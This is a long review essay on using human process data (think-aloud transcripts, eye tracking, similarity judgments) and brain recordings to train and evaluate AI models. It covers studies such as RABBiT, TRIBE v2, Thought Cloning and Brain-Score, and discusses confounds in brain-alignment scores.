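In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) tried using a brain-tuned model in place of a person in an experiment. The model was tuned on brain scans of six people watching the series *Friends*, and it could predict the average brain responses of 324 new people to spoken stories without any of their data. Ten minutes of scans from a new person improved its predictions for that person. For the experiment, they played the model 32 clips of normal speech and matching clips distorted to be unintelligible. The difference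 between its predicted responses to the two sets identified the brain's known language regions, as the same test does in people.

This is a useful check on the model, but neuroscientists already knew where those regions were. The result would be stronger if a tuned model predicted an unknown response and a new experiment then confirmed it, but Toneva's essay does not describe such a case. Toneva also accepts that researchers are still working out how to compare AI models with brains, and that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides. Pooling studies may not easily solve this. When the RABBiT researchers added scans from other datasets, including *The Moth Radio Hour*, the model did not consistently improve, and starting from a larger speech model did not help significantly either.

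## Recording thought as it happens: speech, gaze and similarity judgments

Researchers can also collect richer records of behaviour, which cost much less than brain scans. Process-tracing data are records taken while someone thinks, such as their pauses while working out an answer. Mineault and colleagues want developers to train models on such data, including eye and mouse movements, thoughts spoken aloud, and choices of the odd one out among three images.

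### Thinking aloud

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon analysed transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind as they worked on a problem. One puzzle was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. Everyone who solves it gives the same answer, 526485 + 197485 = 723970, but the transcripts show how they got there. One solver worked out that T is 0 with 1 to carry, so R, the last digit of L + L + 1, must be odd. The solver then concluded from the left-hand column, where D + G = R, that G must be even, before noticing that this column might also receive a carry. It does, and G is 1, but the final answer doesn't show that the solver made this mistake and corrected it.

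In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon described when people's spoken reports of their thoughts can be trusted. People are most reliable when they say what they are already attending to, while they are attending to it. Speaking may slow them down, but it should not change the order of their thoughts. They are less reliable when an experimenter asks them to explain their thinking, which gives them something else to think about, or asks long afterwards, when they have to fill gaps in their memory. Their reports leave out steps that are too fast or too practised to reach attention.

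The think-aloud method fell out of favour largely because coding transcripts by hand takes so long. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the combinations the player had considered. The researchers kept 4,947 attempts from 541 people, mostly dropping recordings without relevant speech. Their human coders would have needed 816 hours to code all the attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took under two hours and cost $74, though its graphs matched the human coders' graphs less closely than those matched each other.

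The graphs can suggest why people fail. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Someone who gives up on them might have tried division and gone wrong, or might never have thought of it. In the study, 47% of the people who failed a problem that needed division never tried it, as far as the graphs show. (Someone who considered division silently would look the same.)

To see whether speaking changes how people think, the researchers gave some of the problems to 60 people without asking them to speak. The people thinking aloud took longer (125 seconds on average, against 118) and were perhaps slightly less successful (49% against 53%, p = 0.067). But the same problems were hard for both groups, which fits Ericsson and Simon's view, although the groups could have found them hard for different reasons.

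Speech can also affect which theory researchers choose. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used recordings of 72 people thinking aloud as they made 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote short programs to explain each person's choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the transcript. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices the language model had not seen.

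The programs written with the transcripts predicted these choices better on average, but for only 60% of the people. For 69%, the best program also belonged to a different family. A common switch was from programs that directly compare the values of the two gambles to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

The better predictions are good evidence that the transcripts contain information that the choices lack. The change of family is harder to interpret. The language model had at most nine choices per person, so two runs on the same choices might also have produced different families, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens.

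Transcripts written by language models may not be a good substitute for recordings of people. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares model-written thoughts with those of real students using a tutoring program and describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

### Where people look and what they click

Eye and mouse tracking don't require people to describe their thinking. Suppose someone is choosing between two flats on a screen that shows each fact only while the mouse is over it. If they check the rent, size and commute of one flat before turning to the other, they are probably forming an overall impression of each. If they go back and forth between the two rents, they are probably comparing one feature at a time. They might choose the same flat either way, so the choice alone might not show how they made it.

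Eye movements can still be ambiguous. Readers look longer at rare or unexpected words, for example. Hollenstein, Bigiolli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Advancing NLP with Cognitive Language Processing Signals* that a long look shows only that more processing took place, not which process it was.

Researchers can also ask people to mark what matters in a picture. The maps that Linsley and colleagues used to make networks better at predicting monkey neurons came from an online game called ClickMe. Players clicked on the most useful parts of a photograph, which then appeared on a blank canvas, and an image-recognition network tried to name the object as quickly as possible. Because the game needed only one person at a time, it produced maps for 196,499 pictures. An earlier game with two human players covered 200 pictures, but its maps were more reliable.

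Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the maps with the parts of each picture that most affected the answers of 84 networks. They found these parts by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would affect a network's answer. The best-matching network agreed with people only 38% as well as people agreed with each other. The most accurate network, which labelled 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, reached 22%. People mostly chose parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a spade, while the networks used more of the background.

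The researchers then trained four networks to rely on the same parts as people. In one of them, agreement with people rose from 29% to 73%, and accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. In a separate test, they gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. As more of the important parts became visible, the retrained network's accuracy improved in a more humanlike way than the original's, although training had not targeted this.

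The maps show what players thought would help their partner, a network, so they are not a direct record of how the players themselves recognised the objects. But the retrained networks also agreed better with the maps from the game with two human players, so they had not just learned what helps a network.

### The odd one out

Odd-one-out choices reveal relationships that labels omit, although they record the result of a judgement rather than the thinking as it unfolds. For example, "lizard", "dog" and "leaf" are just three different labels. If you ask people which is the odd one out, most will probably pick the leaf, while a network that relies on colour and texture might pick the dog.

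Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started with 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. More than a billion sets of three are possible with that many objects, so the choices covered less than half a per cent of them. To get more, the researchers adjusted a large vision network, which they called the teacher, to predict people's choices. The teacher gives each pair of pictures a similarity score S and turns the scores into probabilities:

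probability that a and b are the closest pair = e^S(a,b) / (e^S(a,b) + e^S(a,c) + e^S(b,c))

If lizard and dog score 2, lizard and leaf score 1, and dog and leaf score 0, the probability that the leaf is the odd one out is 7.39/11.11, or 67%. Training brings these probabilities closer to estimates of how likely people are to make each choice.

The teacher model matched people on 61.7% of the test choices, close to the limit of about 67% that exists because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the model to generate similarity judgements for 10 million sets of ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned other vision networks on those judgements.

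They tested these networks on new sets of pictures from broadly different categories. Before fine-tuning, the networks made the same choice as most people between 36% and 57% of the time, when guessing would score 33%. After fine-tuning, they scored between 66% and 69%. The networks also became less certain about the sets that took people longer to judge. The correlation between their uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although the researchers had not trained them on response times.

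Fine-tuning also helped with practical tasks. When the networks had only one labelled example of each category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The networks also did better when the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. On natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The fine-tuned networks became more robust and learned new categories from fewer examples, whereas studies that trained vision networks on brain recordings mostly reported gains in robustness.

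These results compare each network with its own earlier version, so some of the gain could come from copying a strong teacher rather than from the human judgements. But other work also suggests that similarity judgements are useful. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes networks that got better at counting objects, finding matching pictures and separating objects from their background after another group fine-tuned them on human similarity judgements.

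A network that groups lizards with dogs may still reach that grouping by different steps from a person. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks ignore context, a limit that *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) addresses, and that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently. They doubt that developers should always want a perfect match with human judgement, since it has its own flaws.

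### Copying thoughts as well as actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained an agent on actions paired with thoughts. The agent moves through nine simulated rooms, sees only a small area in front of it, and follows instructions to find, move or pick up objects. One part of the agent writes a short thought, such as "open red door to explore", and another part chooses an action based on it. Training mainly lowers a combined error:

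total error = 2 × thought error + action error

The thoughts were synthetic. A program that solves the tasks by fixed rules provided a million demonstrations, and Hu and Clune translated its internal state at each step into English. They then tested the agent on new layouts and instructions, along with several agents that had copied only the actions:

| What the agent copied | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
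| Actions | 91.2% |
| Actions, with twice the data | 91.4% |
| Actions, with twice the data and a larger network | 92.7% |
| Actions, with nearly the same two-part design | 65.5% |
| Actions and thoughts | 96.2% |

Adding thoughts cut the failure rate from 8.8% to 3.8%, and the advantage was larger on tasks harder than those in training. The thoughts also affected what the agent did. When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's, it completed nearly all of even the hardest tasks.

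This was close to the best case for recording thought, because the thoughts came directly from the process that chose the actions. People's commentary may not match the thinking behind their actions. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos of people talking as they play games, and suggest filtering out irrelevant remarks, such as requests to subscribe. It would be much harder to filter out sincere remarks that misdescribe what the player was thinking.

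An early version of the agent failed because it had practised only with correct thoughts. Once it had a mistaken thought, it could follow that thought for thousands of steps without trying anything else. Hu and Clune solved this by gradually making the agent rely on its own thoughts during training. People's written solutions also usually leave out wrong turns, so think-aloud transcripts might teach a model more about recovering from mistakes.

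### Grading each step

Developers already train language models on intermediate steps, but these steps are rarely records of human thinking. In process supervision, a grader scores each step of a written solution, whereas in outcome supervision it scores only the final answer. Suppose a solution simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. An outcome grader would reward it because the answer is right, but a process grader would mark the step wrong. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives such errors as one reason to grade the steps.

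*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compares feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on its outcome. The researchers trained grading models on the same solutions to mathematics problems, using one kind of feedback or the other. Feedback on steps worked better whether they used one solution per problem or 200. A larger grading model, rather than people, supplied the feedback on steps.

Human grading is expensive, so later projects often generate the grades automatically. In a common method, a model finishes the same partial solution many times. If 6 of 8 attempts reach the right answer, the latest step scores 0.75. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) explains that this score represents the chance of later success. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader that learns to find faulty steps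 from data that show only whether each whole solution succeeded.

Any of these methods can give a high grade to a step that nobody thought. The model writes the steps, and the grade measures whether they are valid or promising. Claude's explanation that it had carried the 1 in 36 + 59 would get full marks, even though Claude had added the numbers a different way. A transcript of someone playing the Game of 24 might score badly because most of the combinations they try don't lead to a solution, but it would be a better record of thinking.

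Mineault and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that descriptions of mental processes have already helped in fine-tuning AI systems. They cite *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), which used automatic grades for solutions written by a model, so it is not evidence about human think-aloud data. They recognise that process supervision is difficult when nobody knows the correct steps. Think-aloud data could help because researchers can record the steps people take without first deciding which are correct.

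### Comparisons with brain recordings

Recordings of speech and gaze miss any mental step that people cannot report and that does not affect their eye movements. Someone can say that they recognised a cat by its ears, but not how their visual cortex detected the ears from patches of light. Anderson's argument also still applies, because two different models could produce the same commentary and eye movements as well as the same answers.

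Hollenstein and colleagues directly compared gaze with brain data. They used simultaneous recordings of eye movements and EEG from 12 adults reading sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. They added each signal to the input of language software and measured its performance on four tasks. The scores, out of 100, combine how many correct items the software found with how many of its answers were right:

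| Task | Text only | With gaze | With EEG | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 82.9 | 85.1 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Classifying relationships, such as employer | 57.7 | 62.0 | 65.1 | 60.8 |
| Judging sentiment: positive or negative | 82.5 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| Judging sentiment: positive, negative or neutral | 57.2 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 59.8 |

Gaze helped more on three of the tasks and EEG on the other. Using both never helped more than using the better one alone. The researchers also tried giving each word its average gaze or EEG values, so that the software could process new text without anyone reading it. Gaze still helped consistently, but the results for EEG were mixed.

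The study may understate how useful EEG can be, because averaging the signals across readers, and sometimes across electrodes, discards much of their detail. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes EEG as more direct and comprehensive than eye tracking, but harder to record. The software was also much weaker than current language models. How long people look at a word depends heavily on its length, frequency and predictability. A modern model can estimate all three from text, so gaze data might help it much less.

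Brain recordings may have a clearer advantage when the relevant mental state has little effect on where people look. *Utilizing Cognitive Signals Generated during Human Reading to Enhance Keyphrase Extraction* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's emotions were recognised correctly 72% of the time from EEG and 59% of the time from eye tracking.

Researchers can also combine brain data with similarity judgments from the same people. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) describes fine-tuning models of eight people's visual brain activity to reflect how each person judged similarity. The researchers used a frozen copy of each original model to limit how much fine-tuning changed the predictions of brain activity.

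None of these studies shows whether traces or brain recordings would improve a model more for the same money. Wurgaft and colleagues spent about $4,000 in base pay on 640 speakers, for roughly 360 hours in total. Scanner time often costs hundreds of dollars an hour, so the same sum might pay for a day or less of scanning. Mineault and colleagues suggest having people play the same games under different recording conditions, which would allow a direct comparison of ordinary behaviour with process data.

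## Models fitted to brain activity and what a good fit shows

Recordings of brain activity are closer to a person's thinking than choices, speech or gaze are, but a network trained to reproduce them is still learning to imitate an output. It may reproduce the activity through different steps from the brain's, just as Centaur may predict people's choices through different steps from theirs.

Several groups are now building very large models of this kind. They call them foundation models, because other researchers can adapt them to new subjects and tasks, or digital twins, because researchers can run experiments on the model instead of the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

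### A model of the mouse visual cortex

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. A clamp held each mouse's head still, but the mouse could walk on a treadmill.

Their network has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to calculate what the mouse could see. Another takes in running speed and pupil size, which affect how visual neurons respond. The largest part, the core, turns the video into a set of visual features. The fourth part, the readout, is an encoding model that assigns each neuron a location in the picture and predicts its activity from a weighted sum of 512 features at that location.

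The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice and then froze it. For each new mouse, they fitted only the other three parts. For comparison, they also trained a complete network from scratch on the new mouse alone. They scored both by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, as a share of the noise ceiling. The networks trained from scratch needed more than an hour of recordings to pass 0.65 on new videos in every mouse, while those with the shared core needed less than half an hour.

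The mice also saw stimuli unlike the training videos, including still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots and clouds of moving dots. The shared core helped with all of them. For the stripes, it reached a score of 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video from the new mouse, while the networks trained from scratch needed over an hour. Wang and colleagues also used the model to estimate which orientation a neuron prefers. Among the 43% of neurons with a reasonably strong preference, the estimate was typically within 7° of the one measured in the live animal.

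A further test used a mouse from the MICrONS project, whose researchers had recorded over 70,000 neurons and then used an electron microscope to reconstruct the cells and connections in the same cubic millimetre of brain. Wang and colleagues fitted a readout to each neuron and trained a simple classifier to identify the neuron's anatomical type from the readout's 512 weights. The classifier got 32% right on average across 11 types, against 9% for guessing. The weights still improved the predictions when Wang and colleagues also supplied each neuron's depth. They checked this because cell types lie at different depths and deeper recordings are noisier, so the classifier might have been detecting noise.

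This result is impressive because the model was given no anatomical data. The weights describe each neuron's responses well enough to reveal differences between cell types, but that doesn't show that the model computes those responses the way the cortex does. Its core is made of standard video-processing components and has no counterpart to the cell types the classifier identified.

### Meta's TRIBE v2

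Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (March 2026) announced a model that acts as "a digital twin of human neural activity" and would let neuroscientists test theories without human subjects. The model, described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), uses three existing networks to process the pictures, sound and words of a film clip. Another network combines their internal activity and predicts the fMRI signal across the brain. The researchers trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on 666 hours from another 695.

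In one test dataset, 176 people had watched films in an especially powerful scanner. TRIBE v2 was not trained on their scans, but its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with their average response. A typical participant's scans matched that average only half as well.

The model can predict a group's average brain activity better than most individuals' readings do, without capturing how any one person responds. Suppose 4% of the variation in one person's readings is common to everybody, and the rest is noise or personal differences. Averaging over a large group cancels most of the noise and personal differences, so that person's readings will correlate with the average at about √0.04, or 0.2. The model can exceed that correlation by predicting only the common part.

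The comparison with a simpler model is more informative. The researchers gave a linear encoding model the same features from the three networks, and TRIBE v2 did significantly better on every dataset. TRIBE v2 had therefore learned something from brain data about how to combine those features, but the features themselves came from networks trained on text, sound and video.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also repeated classic experiments on the model. When they flashed pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, the predicted activity was strongest in the regions that real experiments have linked to each category. It also shifted towards the left hemisphere for sentences compared with lists of words. TRIBE v2 had mostly learned from films, short videos and podcasts, so these are real generalisations to artificial experiments. But neuroscientists already knew the answers.

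*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests of TRIBE v2 left out some of the best-established facts about the senses, including the map of the visual field in early visual cortex. Its author predicted before running the model that it would lack this map, because its video features are averages over the whole picture. If so, the model could not be used to repeat Kosslyn's work on the size of imagined letters, which depended on where in the map the activity appeared. The mouse model recovers the map because its readout has to find a location for every neuron.

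### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University announced a more ambitious effort on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026) reports that private donors are funding a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That is around 140 hours per person, compared with an average of about an hour and a half in the TRIBE v2 datasets.

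The recordings will come from a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which can distinguish activity a millimetre or so apart, and a newer kind of MEG with wearable sensors, which lets people move more naturally. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten planned rounds of experiments, each covering a different area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. They will use the scanner and the MEG sensors at different times.

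The team hopes that a model that must match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will show brain activity in more detail than either instrument can. They call this the super-resolution hypothesis and think the detail could rival that of recordings from electrodes inside the brain.

This may work for some details. Suppose a voxel contains two groups of neurons, and the scanner detects only their average rate of 20 spikes per second. Both groups might fire at 20, or one at 10 and the other at 30. If the groups are active at different moments, MEG might help to separate them. But if they could swap rates without changing either instrument's reading, the model's answer would depend on its design or what it had learned from other data. That answer might be correct, but researchers would need electrode recordings to find out.

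### Brunton and Mineault on prediction and the body

On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, the first author of *Cognitive Dark Matter*. According to *The Transmitter*, they disagree about whether good predictions of neural activity lead to an understanding of the brain, and whether researchers also have to model the body to get there.

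The Transmitter's *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity* argues that neural activity depends on more variables than any experiment can control, so a small model built for one experiment will probably fail in another. It predicts that large models built with general methods and trained on vast datasets will do better, as they have elsewhere in AI.

Researchers can also use a predictive model to design experiments. In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues used a network fitted to mouse visual cortex to design the picture that should excite each neuron most. When they showed the pictures to the same mice, the neurons responded strongly. Many of the pictures contained sharp corners and other complex patterns, unlike the simple stripes that textbooks associate with this area. The network gave the researchers specific patterns to investigate, but it did not explain why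 the neurons preferred them.

Critics doubt that prediction alone leads to understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares these models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used for a thousand years to predict the planets' positions. It also describes a network that learned to predict simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them. Even a correct model might be too complicated to teach anyone much. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* contrasts such models with Newton's laws, which its author could use to explain to a nephew why he spins faster on a chair when he pulls in his arms.

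In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) argue that the remaining task is to connect what a model computes to the mechanisms that produce brain activity. On this view, a fitted model is a starting point, and researchers still have to study how it works internally.

Most of these recordings come from passive viewers. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats the brain as an observer, not as a producer of behaviour. In ordinary life, the brain's output changes its next input. For example, someone who hears a noise turns their head, which changes what they see. A model fitted to people lying still in a scanner has no examples of this loop. CATNIP Lab's *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* therefore calls for models that join the brain, the body and the environment.

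Removing running speed and pupil size from the mouse model lowered its accuracy by only 2.8%. This is weak evidence against modelling the body, because a mouse makes little use of its body when its head is clamped in front of a screen.

Brunton's own research shows that adding a body to a model does not guarantee a better explanation. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly. The worm's nervous system received signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network learned by reinforcement to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, even though a worm's nervous system does not control legs. The researchers call the result biologically meaningless because the trained network could make up for the wrong nervous system.

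Mineault also takes the body into account. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 research plan by Mineault and colleagues, included digital twins with simulated bodies. How much the body matters probably depends on the question. A model of passive vision might explain how the cortex detects corners but could hardly explain how a fly keeps its balance.

### Different circuits with the same activity

Pagan and colleagues' rats had to ignore either the side or the pitch of a sound. A brain could do this by changing the input from irrelevant pulses or by changing how its circuit responds to them. In *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) built artificial networks to study the difference between these two mechanisms.

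A network of N neurons has a table J of N × N connection strengths. In a low-rank network, a few pairs of vectors determine the whole table:

J = (m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ) / N

With only one pair, every neuron receives the same signal from the rest of the network, multiplied by that neuron's entry in m₁. Such a network can do the task, but only by changing the input. Zhang and colleagues also designed a network with three pairs that did the task only by changing the circuit's response.

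The two networks' activity looked similar when averaged over trials in the usual way. Irrelevant pulses can remain detectable in a network that changes its input. Suppose the circuit responds only to the first of two numbers, and a relevant pulse arrives as (1, 1) and an irrelevant one as (0, 1). The irrelevant pulse has no lasting effect on the choice, but a decoder can still detect it from the second number.

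Zhang and colleagues did find finer signs of the difference, both in single neurons and across the network. As with behaviour, more detailed measurements can distinguish mechanisms that look the same in averages. But these signs come from simplified networks, so they are a reliable guide to the brain only if its circuits work similarly.

A model can also match the recorded neurons but have the wrong mechanism when other neurons in the circuit are unrecorded. William Qian and colleagues (2024) simulated circuits whose mechanisms they knew, then trained other networks to reproduce the activity of some of the neurons. The trained networks could match those neurons yet appear to have attractors, stable states that activity settles into, when the original circuit had none.

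A made-up example shows how this can happen. After a flash of light, ten hidden neurons fire one after another, and each makes a recorded neuron fire for one step. The recorded neuron is therefore active for ten steps, although it has no memory of its own. Someone who records only that neuron might fit the model

next activity = w × current activity

The best-fitting w is 0.9, because activity continues after nine of the ten active steps. In the fitted model, the neuron keeps itself active, which is wrong. The model's predictions are imperfect because the real activity stops abruptly, but noise could easily hide the mismatch.

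Even very large recordings cover only a small part of the brain. Wang and colleagues recorded roughly 8,000 to 10,000 of the about 70 million neurons in each new mouse's brain. Anderson's proof also applies to the unrecorded neurons, because a model can represent their activity in a different form and compensate for the difference elsewhere.

### What interventions and wiring diagrams add

Silencing the recorded neuron at the fifth step would reveal the mistake. A neuron that sustains its own firing would stay silent afterwards, but the real one would start again at the sixth step, when the next hidden neuron fires.

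Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues (2019) used this approach in mice that had to remember during a delay whether to lick left or right. The activity holding the memory might be able to settle at any point along a line, or only in a few stable states. Both can produce steady firing during the delay. When the researchers briefly disrupted the activity with light, it tended to return to one of a few end points, which favoured the second possibility.

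A wiring diagram, or connectome, rules out circuits that require connections the brain doesn't have. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies, even though they hadn't fitted it to any recordings of neurons.

Many patterns of activity can be possible even when a network's wiring is known, because wiring doesn't show how readily each neuron fires or how strongly each connection acts. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied pairs of simulated networks that had identical wiring but differed in these properties. Training one network to do the same task as the other often left their internal activity quite different. When the researchers also matched the activity of a small subset of neurons, the rest tended to match too.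 This is more encouraging than Qian and colleagues' result, and the main difference is that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar knew the wiring.

Realistic behaviour is poor evidence that a model uses its wiring as an animal does, as the worm-driven fly showed. Comparing the model with others that have different wiring is more useful. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used a fly's own connectome to control a simulated fly. Their network needed less practice to learn to move than networks with other designs. This suggests that the fly's wiring helps control its body, but it doesn't show that the trained network controls the legs as a fly does.

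### Brain-Score and the NeuroAI Turing Test

Most comparisons between AI models and brains use neither interventions nor wiring. Brain-Score, which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, ranks networks by how well they match existing recordings and behaviour. In the original version, an encoding model used a network's internal activity to predict the responses of neurons in two areas of monkey visual cortex. Brain-Score adjusted the results for noise and averaged them with a score for how closely the network's mistakes matched people's. Researchers have since added many more tests, including some for language.

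A ranking identifies the best available network but not whether it is good enough. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard called the NeuroAI Turing Test. Alan Turing's original test concerns only behaviour. Theirs also requires a model's internal activity to be as close to a brain's as another brain's would be:

difference between model and brain ≤ difference between one brain and another

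Suppose a network predicts the activity of a monkey's neurons with a correlation of 0.6, and the noise ceiling is 0.9. By the usual measure, the network reaches 67% of the ceiling. But if another monkey's neural activity also predicts the first monkey's with a correlation of only 0.6, the network passes this part of the test, because we shouldn't expect a model to match one monkey better than other monkeys do.

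How well a network fits brain activity depends on how researchers make the comparison. If they predict one monkey's brain activity from 100 neurons in another monkey, and then from 10,000 units in a network, the comparison unfairly favours the network. The result also depends on the pictures and the measure of similarity they choose.

Passing this test would not guarantee that a model shares the animals' process, because the process can differ between animals. Pagan and colleagues' rats did the same task with different mixtures of mechanisms. A model could be as close to each rat as the rats are to one another and still use a mixture that none of them uses. The test is a strict check of similar activity, but similar activity is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the activity is informative about the mechanism.

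### Confounds in alignment scores

Some high scores have simpler explanations. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in one set of brain scans of people reading sentences. In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the data and found that the high score came partly from how researchers had divided the scans.

Brain scans taken close together in time tend to be similar. Suppose three successive sentences in a passage produce readings of 4, 5 and 6. If the first and third are in the training data and the second is in the test data, a model can predict 5 by averaging its neighbours, without any information about the words. When the sentences were shuffled before being split into training and test data, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

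Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together. Untrained language models still scored above chance, but sentence length and position explained their success. For trained models, length, position and the meanings of individual words explained most of the score, and sentence structure and context added a small amount.

This criticism applies less to some studies. Moussa and colleagues tested their speech models on a whole story that they had left out of training. Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) also used stricter tests and followed language models through their training. Brain alignment rose with the models' knowledge of grammar, and more weakly with their knowledge of the world. Sentence length and position do not change as a model learns, so they cannot explain that rise. The models still fell short of the noise ceiling, which suggests that the near-perfect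 result of 2021 was misleading.

Vision research has a similar problem, because features that occur together in photographs are hard to separate. If a network responded to a cat's fur and a brain to its shape, their activity would still be correlated across ordinary pictures. Bowers and colleagues made this argument in 2022 and called for experiments that vary one feature at a time. James DiCarlo, Schrimpf and colleagues replied that Bowers's group had criticised the leading models without offering an alternative, and that Brain-Score could include such experiments as new tests. Adding them would help, as long as a good average score doesn't hide failure on the tests that best distinguish between explanations.

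Researchers can also choose stimuli on which rival models disagree, an approach the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models of the Brain?* (2026). If two models both predict strong responses to faces, another photograph of a face will not distinguish them. But if one model predicts that a picture will excite a neuron and the other predicts that it won't, the neuron's response will show that at least one model is wrong.

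The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reports that leading models seemed to predict neurons' responses equally well. Differences between the models appeared when researchers used them to create images meant to control the neurons' firing precisely, then showed the images to monkeys.

Language models have passed a simpler version of this test. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted an encoding model to predict people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences from the activity of a GPT-2 model. They then used it to pick new sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language regions. The sentences had the predicted effects in people whose scans were not used in the fitting. Closeness in time cannot explain that success. But the researchers found that the strength of the response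 depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and a model could track both without processing sentences as people do.

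## Proposals to train general AI models on brain data

Neuroscientists fit models to brain activity mainly to study the brain. Some researchers also want to use brain recordings to improve general-purpose AI, including language models. Mineault and colleagues make a detailed case for this in *Cognitive Dark Matter* (revised August 2026).

### Why some abilities might lag behind

AI systems are uneven. They can write hundreds of lines of working code and then make a mistake that a beginner would catch. Mineault and colleagues think this is because models improve fastest where there are plenty of training data and good tests, and some human abilities leave little trace in text. People keep track of their own thinking privately, an insight usually comes only once, and much of social life never reaches the internet. They name six areas where they think this matters:

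| Ability | What people can do | Weakness they see in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Judge what they know and how well a task is going | Overestimating their own abilities |
| Cognitive flexibility | Change strategy when the rules change | Repeating a strategy that keeps failing |
| Lifelong learning | Learn new skills quickly (teenagers learn to drive in a dozen hours) | Needing retraining on huge datasets |
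| Abductive reasoning | Leap from observations to a new explanation | Few examples to learn from |
| Social and common-sense reasoning | Predict what objects and other people will do | Incomplete or mistaken models of the world |
| Emotional intelligence | Recognise feelings and respond well | Tone-deaf or manipulative replies |

Their main example is a chess task. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, to write a web page with three puzzles that a player can win in one move. None did so reliably. The most common fault was an impossible position, such as one where Black is already in check on White's turn. In longer sessions, the coding tool Claude Code kept producing bad positions despite repeated feedback, although it could have checked them with a chess library it had already imported. The researchers blame poor metacognition and flexibility. They accept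 that newer models may not make this particular mistake.

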